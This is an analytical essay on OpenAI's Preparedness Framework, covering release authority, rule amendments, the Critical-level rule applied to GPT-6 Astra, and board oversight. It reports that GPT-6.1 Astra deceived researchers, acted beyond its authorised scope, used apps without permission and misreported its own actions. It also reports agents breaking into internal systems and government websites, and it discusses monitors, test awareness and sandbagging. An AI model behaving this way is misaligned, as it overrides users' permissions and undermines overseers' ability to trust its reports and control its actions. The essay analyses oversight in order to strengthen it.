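The framework sets no qualifications for the delegate and does not require OpenAI to announce or record who it is. Altman could delegate the decision on a release to the head of safety or to the executive in charge of selling the product, and outsiders would not know which. If a release caused harm, a court case might be needed to establish who had made the decision.

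### What the rules forbid and what they leave to judgment

The 2023 rule against deploying a model that scored above medium after safeguards had no clause letting the chief executive make an exception. The way around it was to dispute the rating, which leadership also approved. But the chief executive would then have had to make a specific claim about the model, for example that it was no more persuasive than an ordinary human writer, and the testers' results might have contradicted that claim.

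In the 2025 framework, OpenAI still promises not to deploy a model with High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. When it announced the change, OpenAI said it was introducing "stronger requirements" for what that phrase means in practice. That description is accurate for the evidence in the Safeguards Report, but no rule sets how much remaining risk is too much.

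If a model had High biological capability and skilled attackers needed about 40 hours to get past its refusals, testers under the 2023 rules would have asked whether the protected model still scored high. Under the 2025 rules, someone has to decide whether 40 hours is enough, given how well OpenAI monitors its users and how quickly it bans them. Two careful people could disagree on this without breaking the rules.

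The wording is less clear about what happens if the SAG finds the safeguards inadequate but the chief executive wants to go ahead. The SAG is "responsible for assessing" whether they are sufficient, so on a strict reading, a High model could not be released without a favourable finding. However, leadership makes the final decision on every SAG recommendation, can decide without the SAG, and is responsible for accepting remaining risk. The more natural reading is that the chief executive may conclude that the safeguards are sufficient and release the model.

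OpenAI's companion document on legal requirements, from May 2026, has the same structure. In it, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds further protections that sufficiently minimize the risk. For the governance of releases, the document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive makes the final decision.

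### The power to change the rules

Under the 2023 framework, any team at OpenAI could propose a change to the framework by submitting the new text with the evidence for and against it. In the 2025 version, the SAG reviews proposals and makes a recommendation. Under both versions, leadership then decides as it would on a release, and the board may reverse the decision.

The chief executive can therefore approve changes to the thresholds that are supposed to limit his own decisions. Suppose that under the 2023 rules a model still scored high in persuasion after every available safeguard. The chief executive could hold it back, wait for better safeguards, dispute the score, or approve a new framework that no longer counted persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion and replaced the medium ceiling with a judgment about safeguards. There is no evidence that it did this to release a particular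 model, but it could have made the same change by the same procedure if a model had scored above the limit.

A more direct test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules just as it had early evidence that Astra might be Critical, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. Critics of the amendment power had reason to fear this situation. But OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it rated the model Critical before releasing it with extra safeguards.

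A company also needs to be able to correct its rules, and some of the 2023 ones did need correcting. Amending the framework is more visible than overriding it. OpenAI published both the 2023 and 2025 versions, so critics could compare them line by line, but a chief executive who quietly accepted too much risk on one release might never be found out.

OpenAI could keep this flexibility and close most of the loophole by exempting models already in testing from a changed threshold, or by requiring the directors to approve a change before it takes effect. Neither framework includes either rule. The 2026 companion document has somewhat stricter rules for changes to itself. OpenAI's lawyers oversee those changes, and the company presents material ones to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. It must also publish the changes, with reasons, within 30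 days. But OpenAI does not need the directors' consent, and it could release a model under the new text within those 30 days, before anyone outside the company has read it.

### The argument that the framework guarantees nothing

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) makes the most systematic case that these rules do not bind the company. It uses affordance theory, which studies what an object lets people do, nudges them to do or stops them doing. In the model it applies, an object can demand, request, encourage, discourage, allow or refuse an action, and people can get around all of these except demands and refusals.

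The researchers went through the 2025 framework and gave its main governance provisions one of these labels for leadership, the SAG and the Safety and Security Committee. They also compared the dangers OpenAI tests for with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 kinds. They reached three conclusions:

- OpenAI asks for tests of some risks in a small minority of the 24 kinds, and the framework does not strictly demand any test.
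- The framework encourages the release of models with "medium" dangerous capabilities, because OpenAI dropped the lower levels and attached no safeguards to them.
- The chief executive may release even more dangerous models, since leadership can bypass the SAG or reject its advice, and the board's oversight is only a request.

The only outright refusal in their tables is the clause that stops the SAG from delaying a decision.

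The first conclusion has little bearing on who can stop a catastrophic release. A framework about mass casualties doesn't need to cover unequal performance across social groups, and Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI ran many other tests on o3. The second conclusion is accurate about the current rules, but the 2023 framework also allowed releases at medium, so the rules were not loosened on this point.

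The third conclusion is the most important, and the evidence for it is good, although the labels exaggerate it. The researchers argue that the framework cannot demand anything because it is just a PDF file. By that standard, no company policy could. Yet they count the clause about the SAG, which is in the same PDF, as a refusal. The inconsistency reflects a real difference between the provisions. That clause against delay works because the chief executive appoints the SAG and can act without it. No one inside the company has comparable power to enforce the limits on the chief executive, so those limits depend on the board.

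The paper wrongly says that the chief executive co-leads the Safety and Security Committee, citing its May 2024 membership, and uses this as evidence that the committee is not independent. OpenAI had made the committee independent of management a year before the paper appeared. The paper therefore understates the main check that the chief executive does not control. The researchers acknowledge limits, including that they examined only one document and did not systematically study how it interacts with regulation.

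The paper recommends guaranteed resources, time and independence for the SAG, and a less one-sided decision process. These proposals make sense even if OpenAI's leaders have good intentions. The paper's main claim is about guarantees, though, and a company can do more than its rules require.

### The launch that OpenAI called off

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal broke the story. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). People expected a large improvement on GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in September, especially in doing tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels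 GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other whether it properly reported its actions. Gangwar's summary of the Journal's report adds that the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and used apps without permission.

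Jain said this version "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle is not much use, but one that keeps trying when it lacks a permission may find a way around the restriction. If it then reports its work inaccurately, the user has no reason to check.

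News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or delayed it. Both descriptions are partly right, because OpenAI cancelled the October launch and released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

#### Who made the decision

The Associated Press attributes the decision to OpenAI and the concerns to its researchers. It quotes Jain but does not say whether Altman or anyone else made the final choice, and it does not mention the SAG or the board. Under the framework, the decision belonged to Altman or his delegate. But there may have been no formal decision, if the safety staff and the product team agreed to withdraw the model before it reached the SAG.

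It is also unclear which rule applied. Overstepping permission and misreporting are not tracked categories. But the 2025 framework lists deception under a research category called Undermining Safeguards, and the safeguards on any model rated High or Critical in a tracked category must work despite such behaviour. GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, so a stronger successor probably would have been too, and the SAG would have had good reason to look at it.

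A second possibility is OpenAI's promise, after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, to treat deception and poor reliability as reasons to block a launch. Jain's reference to a "bar" for safety and alignment fits this promise at least as well as the framework. If so, the best-known stop to a release in OpenAI's history came from a commitment that OpenAI made in a blog post without specifying who would decide.

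#### How much the case proves

The shelving is good evidence that tests can stop a launch at OpenAI a few weeks before it is due. The most worrying result for GPT-4o came after its release, but this one came in time, and the company accepted a delay.

It was a fairly easy case, however. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra and had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna a week earlier, so it was giving up an upgrade rather than its only flagship. It was also short of computing power. Earlier that month, it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of demand for Astra (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

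The timing made a release even harder to defend. The week before, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. Releasing a model that was worse at staying within its instructions would have looked reckless, particularly with AI executives due to meet President Trump the next day. The result was also unusually clear, because the new model did worse than the one it was meant to replace, so nobody had to argue about where an absolute threshold lay.

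More importantly, there is no sign that OpenAI's leaders wanted to release the model. The chief executive's final say matters most when he disagrees with his advisers' objections. Altman had been publicly calling for the industry to slow down, and shelving the model fit that position. The case is therefore little evidence of whether the SAG could have stopped a launch he wanted, or whether the directors would have stepped in. In the reported dispute over o1, which is closer to that kind of disagreement, the staff who objected lost.

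### One accountable person

There is a serious argument for giving the decision to one person. On a committee, each member can assume that someone else has checked the difficult part, and nobody may have to answer for the outcome. Advisers may also be franker when their only job is to advise. A safety group that looks only at danger is also not well placed to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, including protections that a new model might give to hospitals or software companies.

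At OpenAI, as at most companies, the chief executive decides and the directors can dismiss them. The Preparedness Framework also requires the company to publish its reasoning for major releases, so the decision-maker has to give some account of the choice.

The argument for a single accountable decision-maker depends on someone being able to hold that person to account. OpenAI's directors tried to do this by dismissing Sam Altman in November 2023, but within five days he was back and most of them were gone. Coggins and colleagues cite this failure as a reason to doubt the board's oversight. It shows that the formal power to dismiss a chief executive may be of little use if the staff side with the chief executive, though it does not prove that a later board would fail too. The chief executive's right to delegate the decision weakens the argument further, because a single accountable decision-maker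 is useful only if people know who it is.

A compromise would leave the decision to the chief executive but, for the riskiest models, also require the agreement of a head of safety whom only the board could dismiss. OpenAI has proposed giving senior managers a similar veto over training runs, but those managers work for the chief executive.

### Commercial pressure

The chief executive also faces the strongest pressure to release. Altman answers to investors, has to raise money for computing power, and watches what Google and Anthropic launch. A chief executive can be sincere about safety and still judge doubtful evidence generously when a delay would be expensive. The 2025 framework gives him a standard, "sufficiently", that is easy to stretch a little with each decision.

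OpenAI's leaders now make a version of this argument. In September 2026, Altman told staff that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to Siddiqui, who noted that agreement could be hard to reach. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes a later post in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that a lab that holds back on its own can lose ground to competitors. In an October policy paper, OpenAI called for government measures that "shift incentives" so that safety keeps pace with capabilities.

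This is a candid admission from a company, and it counts against relying on its chief executive's judgment alone. If holding back is so hard that it takes rivals and governments to make it feasible, a framework that leaves the decision to one executive is weakest when competition is closest. The clause on rivals' releases adds to the problem.

Pressure can also favour caution. After the attack on Hugging Face and the lawsuits over ChatGPT, another public failure could have harmed OpenAI more than a late upgrade, which may partly explain why GPT-6.1 Astra was easy to give up. But this pressure is strongest after an accident and for faults that users would notice, and much weaker for a rare catastrophic misuse that has never happened.

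Altman and Brockman propose shared rules that would take some of the decision away from the chief executive. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and each would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going past a limit. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not yet specify the first limit or what a developer would have to do to pass.

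## The rule for models at the highest risk level

Only one rule in the Preparedness Framework can stop OpenAI from building a model, rather than releasing it. It applies to models at the highest risk level, called critical, even if the company never intends to sell them. OpenAI wrote the rule in December 2023 and first had to use it in August 2026, for GPT-6 Astra.

### The 2023 rule and its example

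Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could keep developing a model only if it scored high or below after safeguards. If OpenAI forecast that a model would reach critical, it committed to having safeguards ready by then, and it could keep making the model more capable only if it could "reasonably assure" itself that this was safe. The limit for release was one level lower, so OpenAI could keep training a model that stayed at high but could not release it.

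A score after safeguards is an odd measure for a model still in development, because the researchers who train it normally also have the version without safeguards. OpenAI partly addressed this with an extra requirement for "dependable evidence" that a model rated critical before safeguards would not begin critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to. OpenAI did not explain what would count as dependable, but stricter customer checks could not have met the requirement, because it concerned the model's own behavior.

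OpenAI's second example scenario, about hacking, shows the rule applied from start to finish. The Preparedness team forecasts that a model will reach critical risk within six months and asks for a fast-track review. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the chief executive accept the forecast, and OpenAI stops training the model and strengthens its security against theft. The SAG consults the relevant teams and proposes safeguards, the chief executive approves them, and the board does not overrule the decision. The Preparedness team tests the model every month, with and without the safeguards, and rates the model high risk with them in place. If OpenAI can find qualified auditors, they confirm the result before any training that would take the model to critical risk.

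The scenario is stricter than the rule it illustrates. The rule allowed OpenAI to continue training until the model reached the critical risk level, but in the scenario training stops as soon as the chief executive accepts a forecast. The scenario also gives OpenAI up to six months to prepare.

### The 2025 rule

The 2025 framework states the rule in two ways. The main text requires a model that reaches Critical to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm during development. In the table of thresholds, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Together, these require OpenAI to write a standard and then meet it. But the promised halt ends once the standard exists, and writing a standard is much quicker than building the protections.

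The framework also had no standard for Critical models. Its appendix describes safeguards and security practices only for High models. OpenAI wrote that its approach to Critical models would have to withstand malicious people inside or outside the company, as well as misaligned models. It said that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

OpenAI dropped its 2023 requirement for separate evidence about the model's conduct. For High models, it lists several ways to guard against misalignment. OpenAI can show that the model has sound values, that it follows instructions, that monitoring would catch misbehaviour, or that the model lacks the access to do damage. One of these can be enough for a given danger. If the same approach carries over to Critical models, OpenAI could rely on containing a model that it could not show was well behaved. This may be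 realistic, since good behaviour is hard to prove, but the 2023 requirement did not allow it.

### Astra from July to September 2026

The first halt came before anyone had applied the Critical rule to Astra. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI paused research-cluster runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, including some of Astra's training. OpenAI has not given exact dates for the two-week stop, but later tied it to the break-in and not to Astra's rating.

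On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability. The test results were only a few days old. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra except where it met stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger encryption of the model's weights. Axios broke the news. Its article *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who had told a security conference earlier that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

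By 18 August, OpenAI had yet to move a significant number of Astra workloads to more secure systems. It was moving safety and alignment work first, in keeping with the 2023 rule's exception for such work. The company was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it studied smaller ones.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, saying that its new safety and security requirements were in place, but it continued to hold back some smaller experiments. It has said the larger runs it held back were training for future versions of Astra, so the longest hold delayed those versions more than Astra itself.

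On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and, in the same announcement, judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

#### Why OpenAI rated it Critical

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

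In tests led by human experts, Astra built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

The first part of the Critical definition refers to "many" well-protected systems. OpenAI's public evidence covers a browser engine, a browser and an operating system, so the company had to judge whether these counted as "many". It chose the more cautious reading, although this made the release harder to justify.

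#### The safeguards and what they cost

OpenAI had to address both people misusing Astra and Astra acting on its own. In tests using jailbreak prompts that sought help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. The comparison probably favors Astra slightly, because OpenAI used attacker models to write the fixed prompts specifically to beat earlier GPT models, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). However, half of the prompts came from an attacker not used in Astra's training, which makes the result more convincing. For the requests that still get through, OpenAI relies on separate filters, account monitoring and access limits.

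To test Astra's own behaviour, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, pursued those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was still flagged for serious misbehaviour, about half as many times as Sol.

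These results are the closest thing to the "dependable evidence" of the 2023 rule. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that seeing no failures does not prove a model is reliable in every setting, partly because a model may recognize that it is being tested. OpenAI had also acknowledged on release day that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. Reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways OpenAI checks what the model is doing.

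Monitoring also used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored, though the share varies a lot between tasks. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. Since 7 August, the monitoring has covered all internal use of Astra with tools. At release, OpenAI extended a similar system to customers, and that system may pause or stop their tasks by mistake.

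The version that most customers received is also limited and refuses advanced attack work, including writing code that demonstrates a flaw, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI gave those functions first to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI conceded in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that the restriction also hinders legitimate security work. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin said that without safeguards the same abilities could make attackers more effective.

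### Whether OpenAI followed its own text

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before Astra reached Critical, but it did not. It was still rewriting the framework in mid-August. On 1 September it judged Astra by the definition of Critical in the April 2025 version, and the system card published on release day refers to "our current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, three months after the release.

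There is therefore no public record of anyone approving a revision. OpenAI had also said that it would review and potentially update the framework at least once a year. The first anniversary passed in April 2026, and OpenAI may have reviewed the framework without changing it.

OpenAI wrote that it "expected" to make the update, which is weaker than a promise. Still, a published revision would have let outsiders see the Critical standard before OpenAI had a Critical model to release. Instead, OpenAI described its measures in a series of announcements and, in the last one, concluded that they were enough.

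It is harder to say whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt development. Read strictly, the instruction required OpenAI to stop all development of Astra once the model was Critical, until it had specified the safeguards. OpenAI stopped only the work that did not meet its new controls. It has two reasonable defences. On 7 August it had said only that it could not rule out Critical capability, so it may not have considered the halt to be in force. Or it may already have specified the controls by then, in which case the halt ended almost as soon as it began. Even with these defences, an outsider cannot check whether OpenAI complied, because it did not publish a dated document that it called its Critical standard.

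The 2023 rules would have been harder to satisfy. OpenAI would have had to rerun its hacking tests on the protected version of Astra, which would have needed a score of high or lower for further development and medium or lower for release. Limiting access to trusted users might have counted towards the lower score, since OpenAI had named it as a possible safeguard. OpenAI gave no such score for Astra, so it is unclear whether the model would have passed.

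### The case that the rule worked

The rule changed OpenAI's behavior. The company announced an unwelcome finding within a day, before it was sure of the result, and accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research. Axios reported that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risk. A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration about the delay voluntarily, so the company does not seem to have acted under orders.

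It also kept a kind of commitment that Anthropic had given up. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its ability to control them, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections. When OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the sort of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems during testing, so its confidence was open to question.

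The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* describes the pause as another case of the framework having a real effect, after OpenAI tightened its controls as its models neared "the top bar for biology". That precedent is weaker than it sounds because, by OpenAI's account, the threshold its models were approaching in June 2025 was High, which did not require a halt in development.

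The rule's own effect is hard to measure because the Hugging Face break-in had already led OpenAI to stop training and begin rebuilding its security before it suspected that Astra was Critical. Without the break-in, OpenAI would not have taken either step by the time of the Critical finding, and a full pause would have been more disruptive. The rule probably made the slowdown longer and broader.

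### The case that OpenAI cleared its own bar

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran most of the tests, chose the safeguards, judged them sufficient and decided when to restart training. Its announcement of 1 September uses "we" throughout and does not mention the SAG, the chief executive or the board. It is also unclear which group at OpenAI ran its tests, since OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether the Preparedness team still existed in August.

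AI Lab Watch had called even the High standard "super vague", and OpenAI had no written standard for Critical. Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% is impressive compared with Sol's, but OpenAI had not published a pass mark, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a rate of 85% would have stopped the release. Without a written standard, even an honest company could settle on whatever level its model reaches.

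OpenAI also tested whether Astra was near the Critical level in biology, using four tests of skills related to designing viruses and proteins. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. It came closest when predicting whether altered versions of a virus shell will assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and says they were difficult to set. For the three newer tests, it relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Publishing the thresholds with the results lets critics challenge them, and OpenAI could also publish thresholds and results for its cybersecurity safeguards.

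The rating for AI self-improvement is more puzzling. OpenAI decided that Astra did not reach even High, which it defines as an effect equal to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Yet the company has said that its agents produce more than three days of research output for each day its researchers work. The two statements may be compatible if the second describes later models or if much of that output is less useful than an engineer's. But the Critical rule matters most in this category, where Critical means that AI does all the research by itself or that progress runs at five times its 2024 speed for several months. If OpenAI is reluctant to rate models High, it loses its early warning that they are approaching Critical.

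Three days after the release, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He hoped for voluntary slowdowns until developers had common safety standards. His statement is consistent with the release, since he allowed for some further time, but it suggests he did not think passing an internal check settled the matter.

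### Limits shared between labs

OpenAI has since proposed that companies set some of these limits together. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and common rules for reporting incidents. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed agreed limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Such a limit would resemble the Critical rule, but OpenAI could not change it alone.

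About a week earlier, Pachocki had suggested a way to measure such a limit, which *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes at length. He would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token, or piece of text, before seeing it, so a lower figure means better prediction. Pachocki expects new and transformative abilities when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which ones. Developers would stop at an agreed figure until they had reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

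With a limit based on perplexity, nobody has to guess in advance which dangerous skill to test for, and a model cannot easily hide its ability by deliberately doing badly in a hacking exercise. Davidmanheim objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its average −log *p* per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total −log *p* of 1,000. If one splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,500, their averages are 0.80 and 0.67, and the second appears to have passed Pachocki's range although it is no better at prediction. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion. Pachocki also wrote that the limits would rest on "other measurements", which he would need anyway because a perplexity score does not show whether a model can break into a browser.

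## The board's power to reverse a decision and its Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's directors can reverse any decision the chief executive makes about a release. They have had this power since December 2023, and under the 2025 framework they can also require a different course of action, such as more testing or a release to fewer customers. There is no public record of the board reversing a decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a small group of directors, does most of the checking and can delay a launch.

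When OpenAI announced the first framework, Thorbecke reported that the board had the "final say" on releases. That is correct in that nobody at OpenAI can overrule the board, but a model can be released without the directors making a decision.

### Reversing a decision and approving one

If a company's rules require the directors to approve a release, the product waits until they do. Executives have to bring them the evidence, and directors who are not satisfied can withhold their votes. If the directors can only reverse a decision, the release goes ahead unless they learn of it, find a fault in it, agree among themselves and tell the chief executive to stop. In both worked examples in OpenAI's 2023 framework, the directors receive the documents and do not overrule the decision, and OpenAI treats their silence as enough for it to stand.

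When directors are busy or divided, a rule requiring their approval would delay a release, but OpenAI's rule lets it go ahead unless the board reverses the decision. For example, a launch could proceed even if half the directors had not read the test results.

There are good reasons to let the board reverse release decisions rather than require it to approve them. OpenAI releases new models and updates constantly, and directors who had to sign off on each one would probably start signing without reading. The power to reverse a decision lets them concentrate on the few releases that worry them, and it leaves no doubt that the chief executive is responsible. These reasons are much less convincing for models rated Critical, because there are so few of them. Requiring the directors' approval at that level would have taken perhaps a few meetings in 2026.

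Directors need information and time to reverse a decision. Those who found out about ChatGPT from Twitter could not have stopped its release, whatever their formal powers. Neither framework requires any gap between the chief executive's decision and the launch. OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards were sufficient and released the model two days later. The directors may have seen the evidence well before that, but the framework did not guarantee that they would.

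A reversal is less useful the later it comes. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as it did within about a day when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users. But it can't recall weights it has published or undo an attack that someone has carried out with the model's help.

Directors also need enough expertise to recognise a bad argument. The 2025 standard makes this harder, because a director can't just check a score against a ceiling. They must also be willing to overrule a chief executive whose judgment they usually trust. A framework can't make directors willing to do that, and the board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 probably made it harder.

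### What the directors see

Under the 2023 rules, the Safety Advisory Group's (SAG's) reports were due to reach the board at the same time as the company's leadership, so directors did not have to ask for them. OpenAI described the group's purpose as helping both leadership and the board prepare for "the safety decisions they need to make".

By 2025 the directors were less directly involved in release decisions. OpenAI now writes that the SSC "provides oversight" of leadership's decisions. The committee can see the company's processes, review decisions, and require reports and information from leadership. The full board keeps the power to reverse decisions.

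Directors can require reports, and leadership has no stated ground for refusing, but this right helps only directors who know what to ask for. Suppose the SAG warns on Monday that a model's safeguards are too weak, the chief executive disagrees on Tuesday, and the launch is on Thursday. The directors would have received the warning on Monday under the 2023 rules, but under the 2025 rules they might receive it only if one of them asked that week whether the SAG had objected.

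An earlier promise closes part of this gap. In September 2024 OpenAI said that company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee would have regular contact with the safety and security teams. If OpenAI keeps to this, the committee hears about every major release. But the briefings come from the people whose decision the committee is checking, and OpenAI did not mention including the SAG's advice. The contact with staff may matter more, because an engineer who thinks a test went badly can go straight to a director.

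The 2025 text also leaves unclear which board can reverse a decision. It refers to a single board, but it was written before October 2025, when OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took control of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The corporation builds and sells the models, and it and the nonprofit each have their own board. The distinction matters because the committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board.

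### The first committee

The board formed the SSC on 28 May 2024, less than ten days after OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, Fortune reported. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just left. Leike said publicly that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. In its post announcing the committee, OpenAI also said it had begun training its next frontier model.

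Superalignment was a research team with no say over releases, although *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) describes it as an earlier safety board that Altman had dismantled and the committee replaced. When OpenAI closed the team, it lost people who might have raised objections, and the new committee did not replace them.

OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead the committee: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five senior employees joined them: chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, security chief Matt Knight, and three people who led safety work, Aleksander Madry (Preparedness), Lilian Weng (Safety Systems) and John Schulman (alignment research).

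Six of the nine members, including Altman, therefore worked for OpenAI. The company said it would also consult outside experts who were not members, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin.

The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was to evaluate and develop OpenAI's safety processes over 90 days. Including the people who ran those processes made some sense for that task, since they knew where the weaknesses were. But the committee would have been a very poor check on releases, because Altman would have been advising the board on his own decisions, and Madry on the tests that his own team ran.

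The committee's membership changed during the review. Paul Nakasone joined in June when he became a director. In July OpenAI moved Madry out of Preparedness, and in August the board added Zico Kolter.

Kolter brought technical knowledge that the other outside directors lacked. OpenAI (2024) noted that in 2023 Kolter's team had developed automated methods for getting past the safeguards of language models. Most releases now depend on a closely related question, whether safeguards will hold against people trying to defeat them. OpenAI also listed Kolter's outside roles at the engineering company Bosch and at Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup. Kolter, the future chair, joined on 8 August and took part in less than three weeks of the review, because the 90 days ended on the 26th.

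### Independence from management

OpenAI announced the result on 16 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Altman, Taylor and the five employees were no longer members. The committee would oversee launches "along with the full board" and have the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

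| | May 2024 | September 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Bret Taylor | Zico Kolter | Zico Kolter |
| Other directors | D'Angelo, Seligman, Altman | D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman | Paul Christiano and, apparently, the same three |
| Other OpenAI employees | Five | None | None |
| Power over releases | Advises the board | Can delay a release, along with the full board | Can require safety measures, including a halt to a release |

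"Independent" here means independent of management. All four members were OpenAI directors, and the committee answered to the board, on which Altman still sat. Removing him from the committee was still the most useful change, because directors could now raise doubts about a launch without the person who wanted it in the room.

Morris presents the new authority as a large increase in power, which it was for the committee. The full board gained much less, because for nine months it had already had the power to reverse release decisions. OpenAI added a group specifically responsible for reviewing launches and the option of delaying a launch, a milder step than reversing the decision. Directors who would hesitate to overrule a chief executive may be willing to ask for two more weeks.

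OpenAI did not say whether the committee could delay a release alone or needed the full board to agree. If it needed the full board, Altman would have been one of the directors discussing the delay. OpenAI also did not say who decides when a concern has been "addressed". If the committee decides, it can delay a release indefinitely, which amounts to a veto, but if management decides, it can end the delay by saying the problem is fixed. The state agreements of October 2025 settled part of this by letting the committee itself require safety measures, up to halting a release.

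### What became of the other recommendations

The committee's other recommendations concerned security, openness, work with outside organizations and a single safety framework. OpenAI said it was adopting all of them.

On security, OpenAI planned to tighten limits on which employees could see which information and to hire more staff for round-the-clock monitoring. It was also considering an industry centre where AI companies would share warnings about threats, but did not mention the centre when it listed its security work for the Paris summit five months later. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the rest it did. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's own models broke into its internal systems and could read hundreds of stored secrets. Tighter limits on access should restrict that kind of spread, though the committee probably had human thieves in mind.

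The recommendation on openness was the vaguest. OpenAI said it would "look for more ways" to explain its safety work and pointed to its system cards, but the committee's own work remained out of public view. OpenAI published cards for o1 in December 2024 and for Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025. It released GPT-4.1 without one in April 2025.

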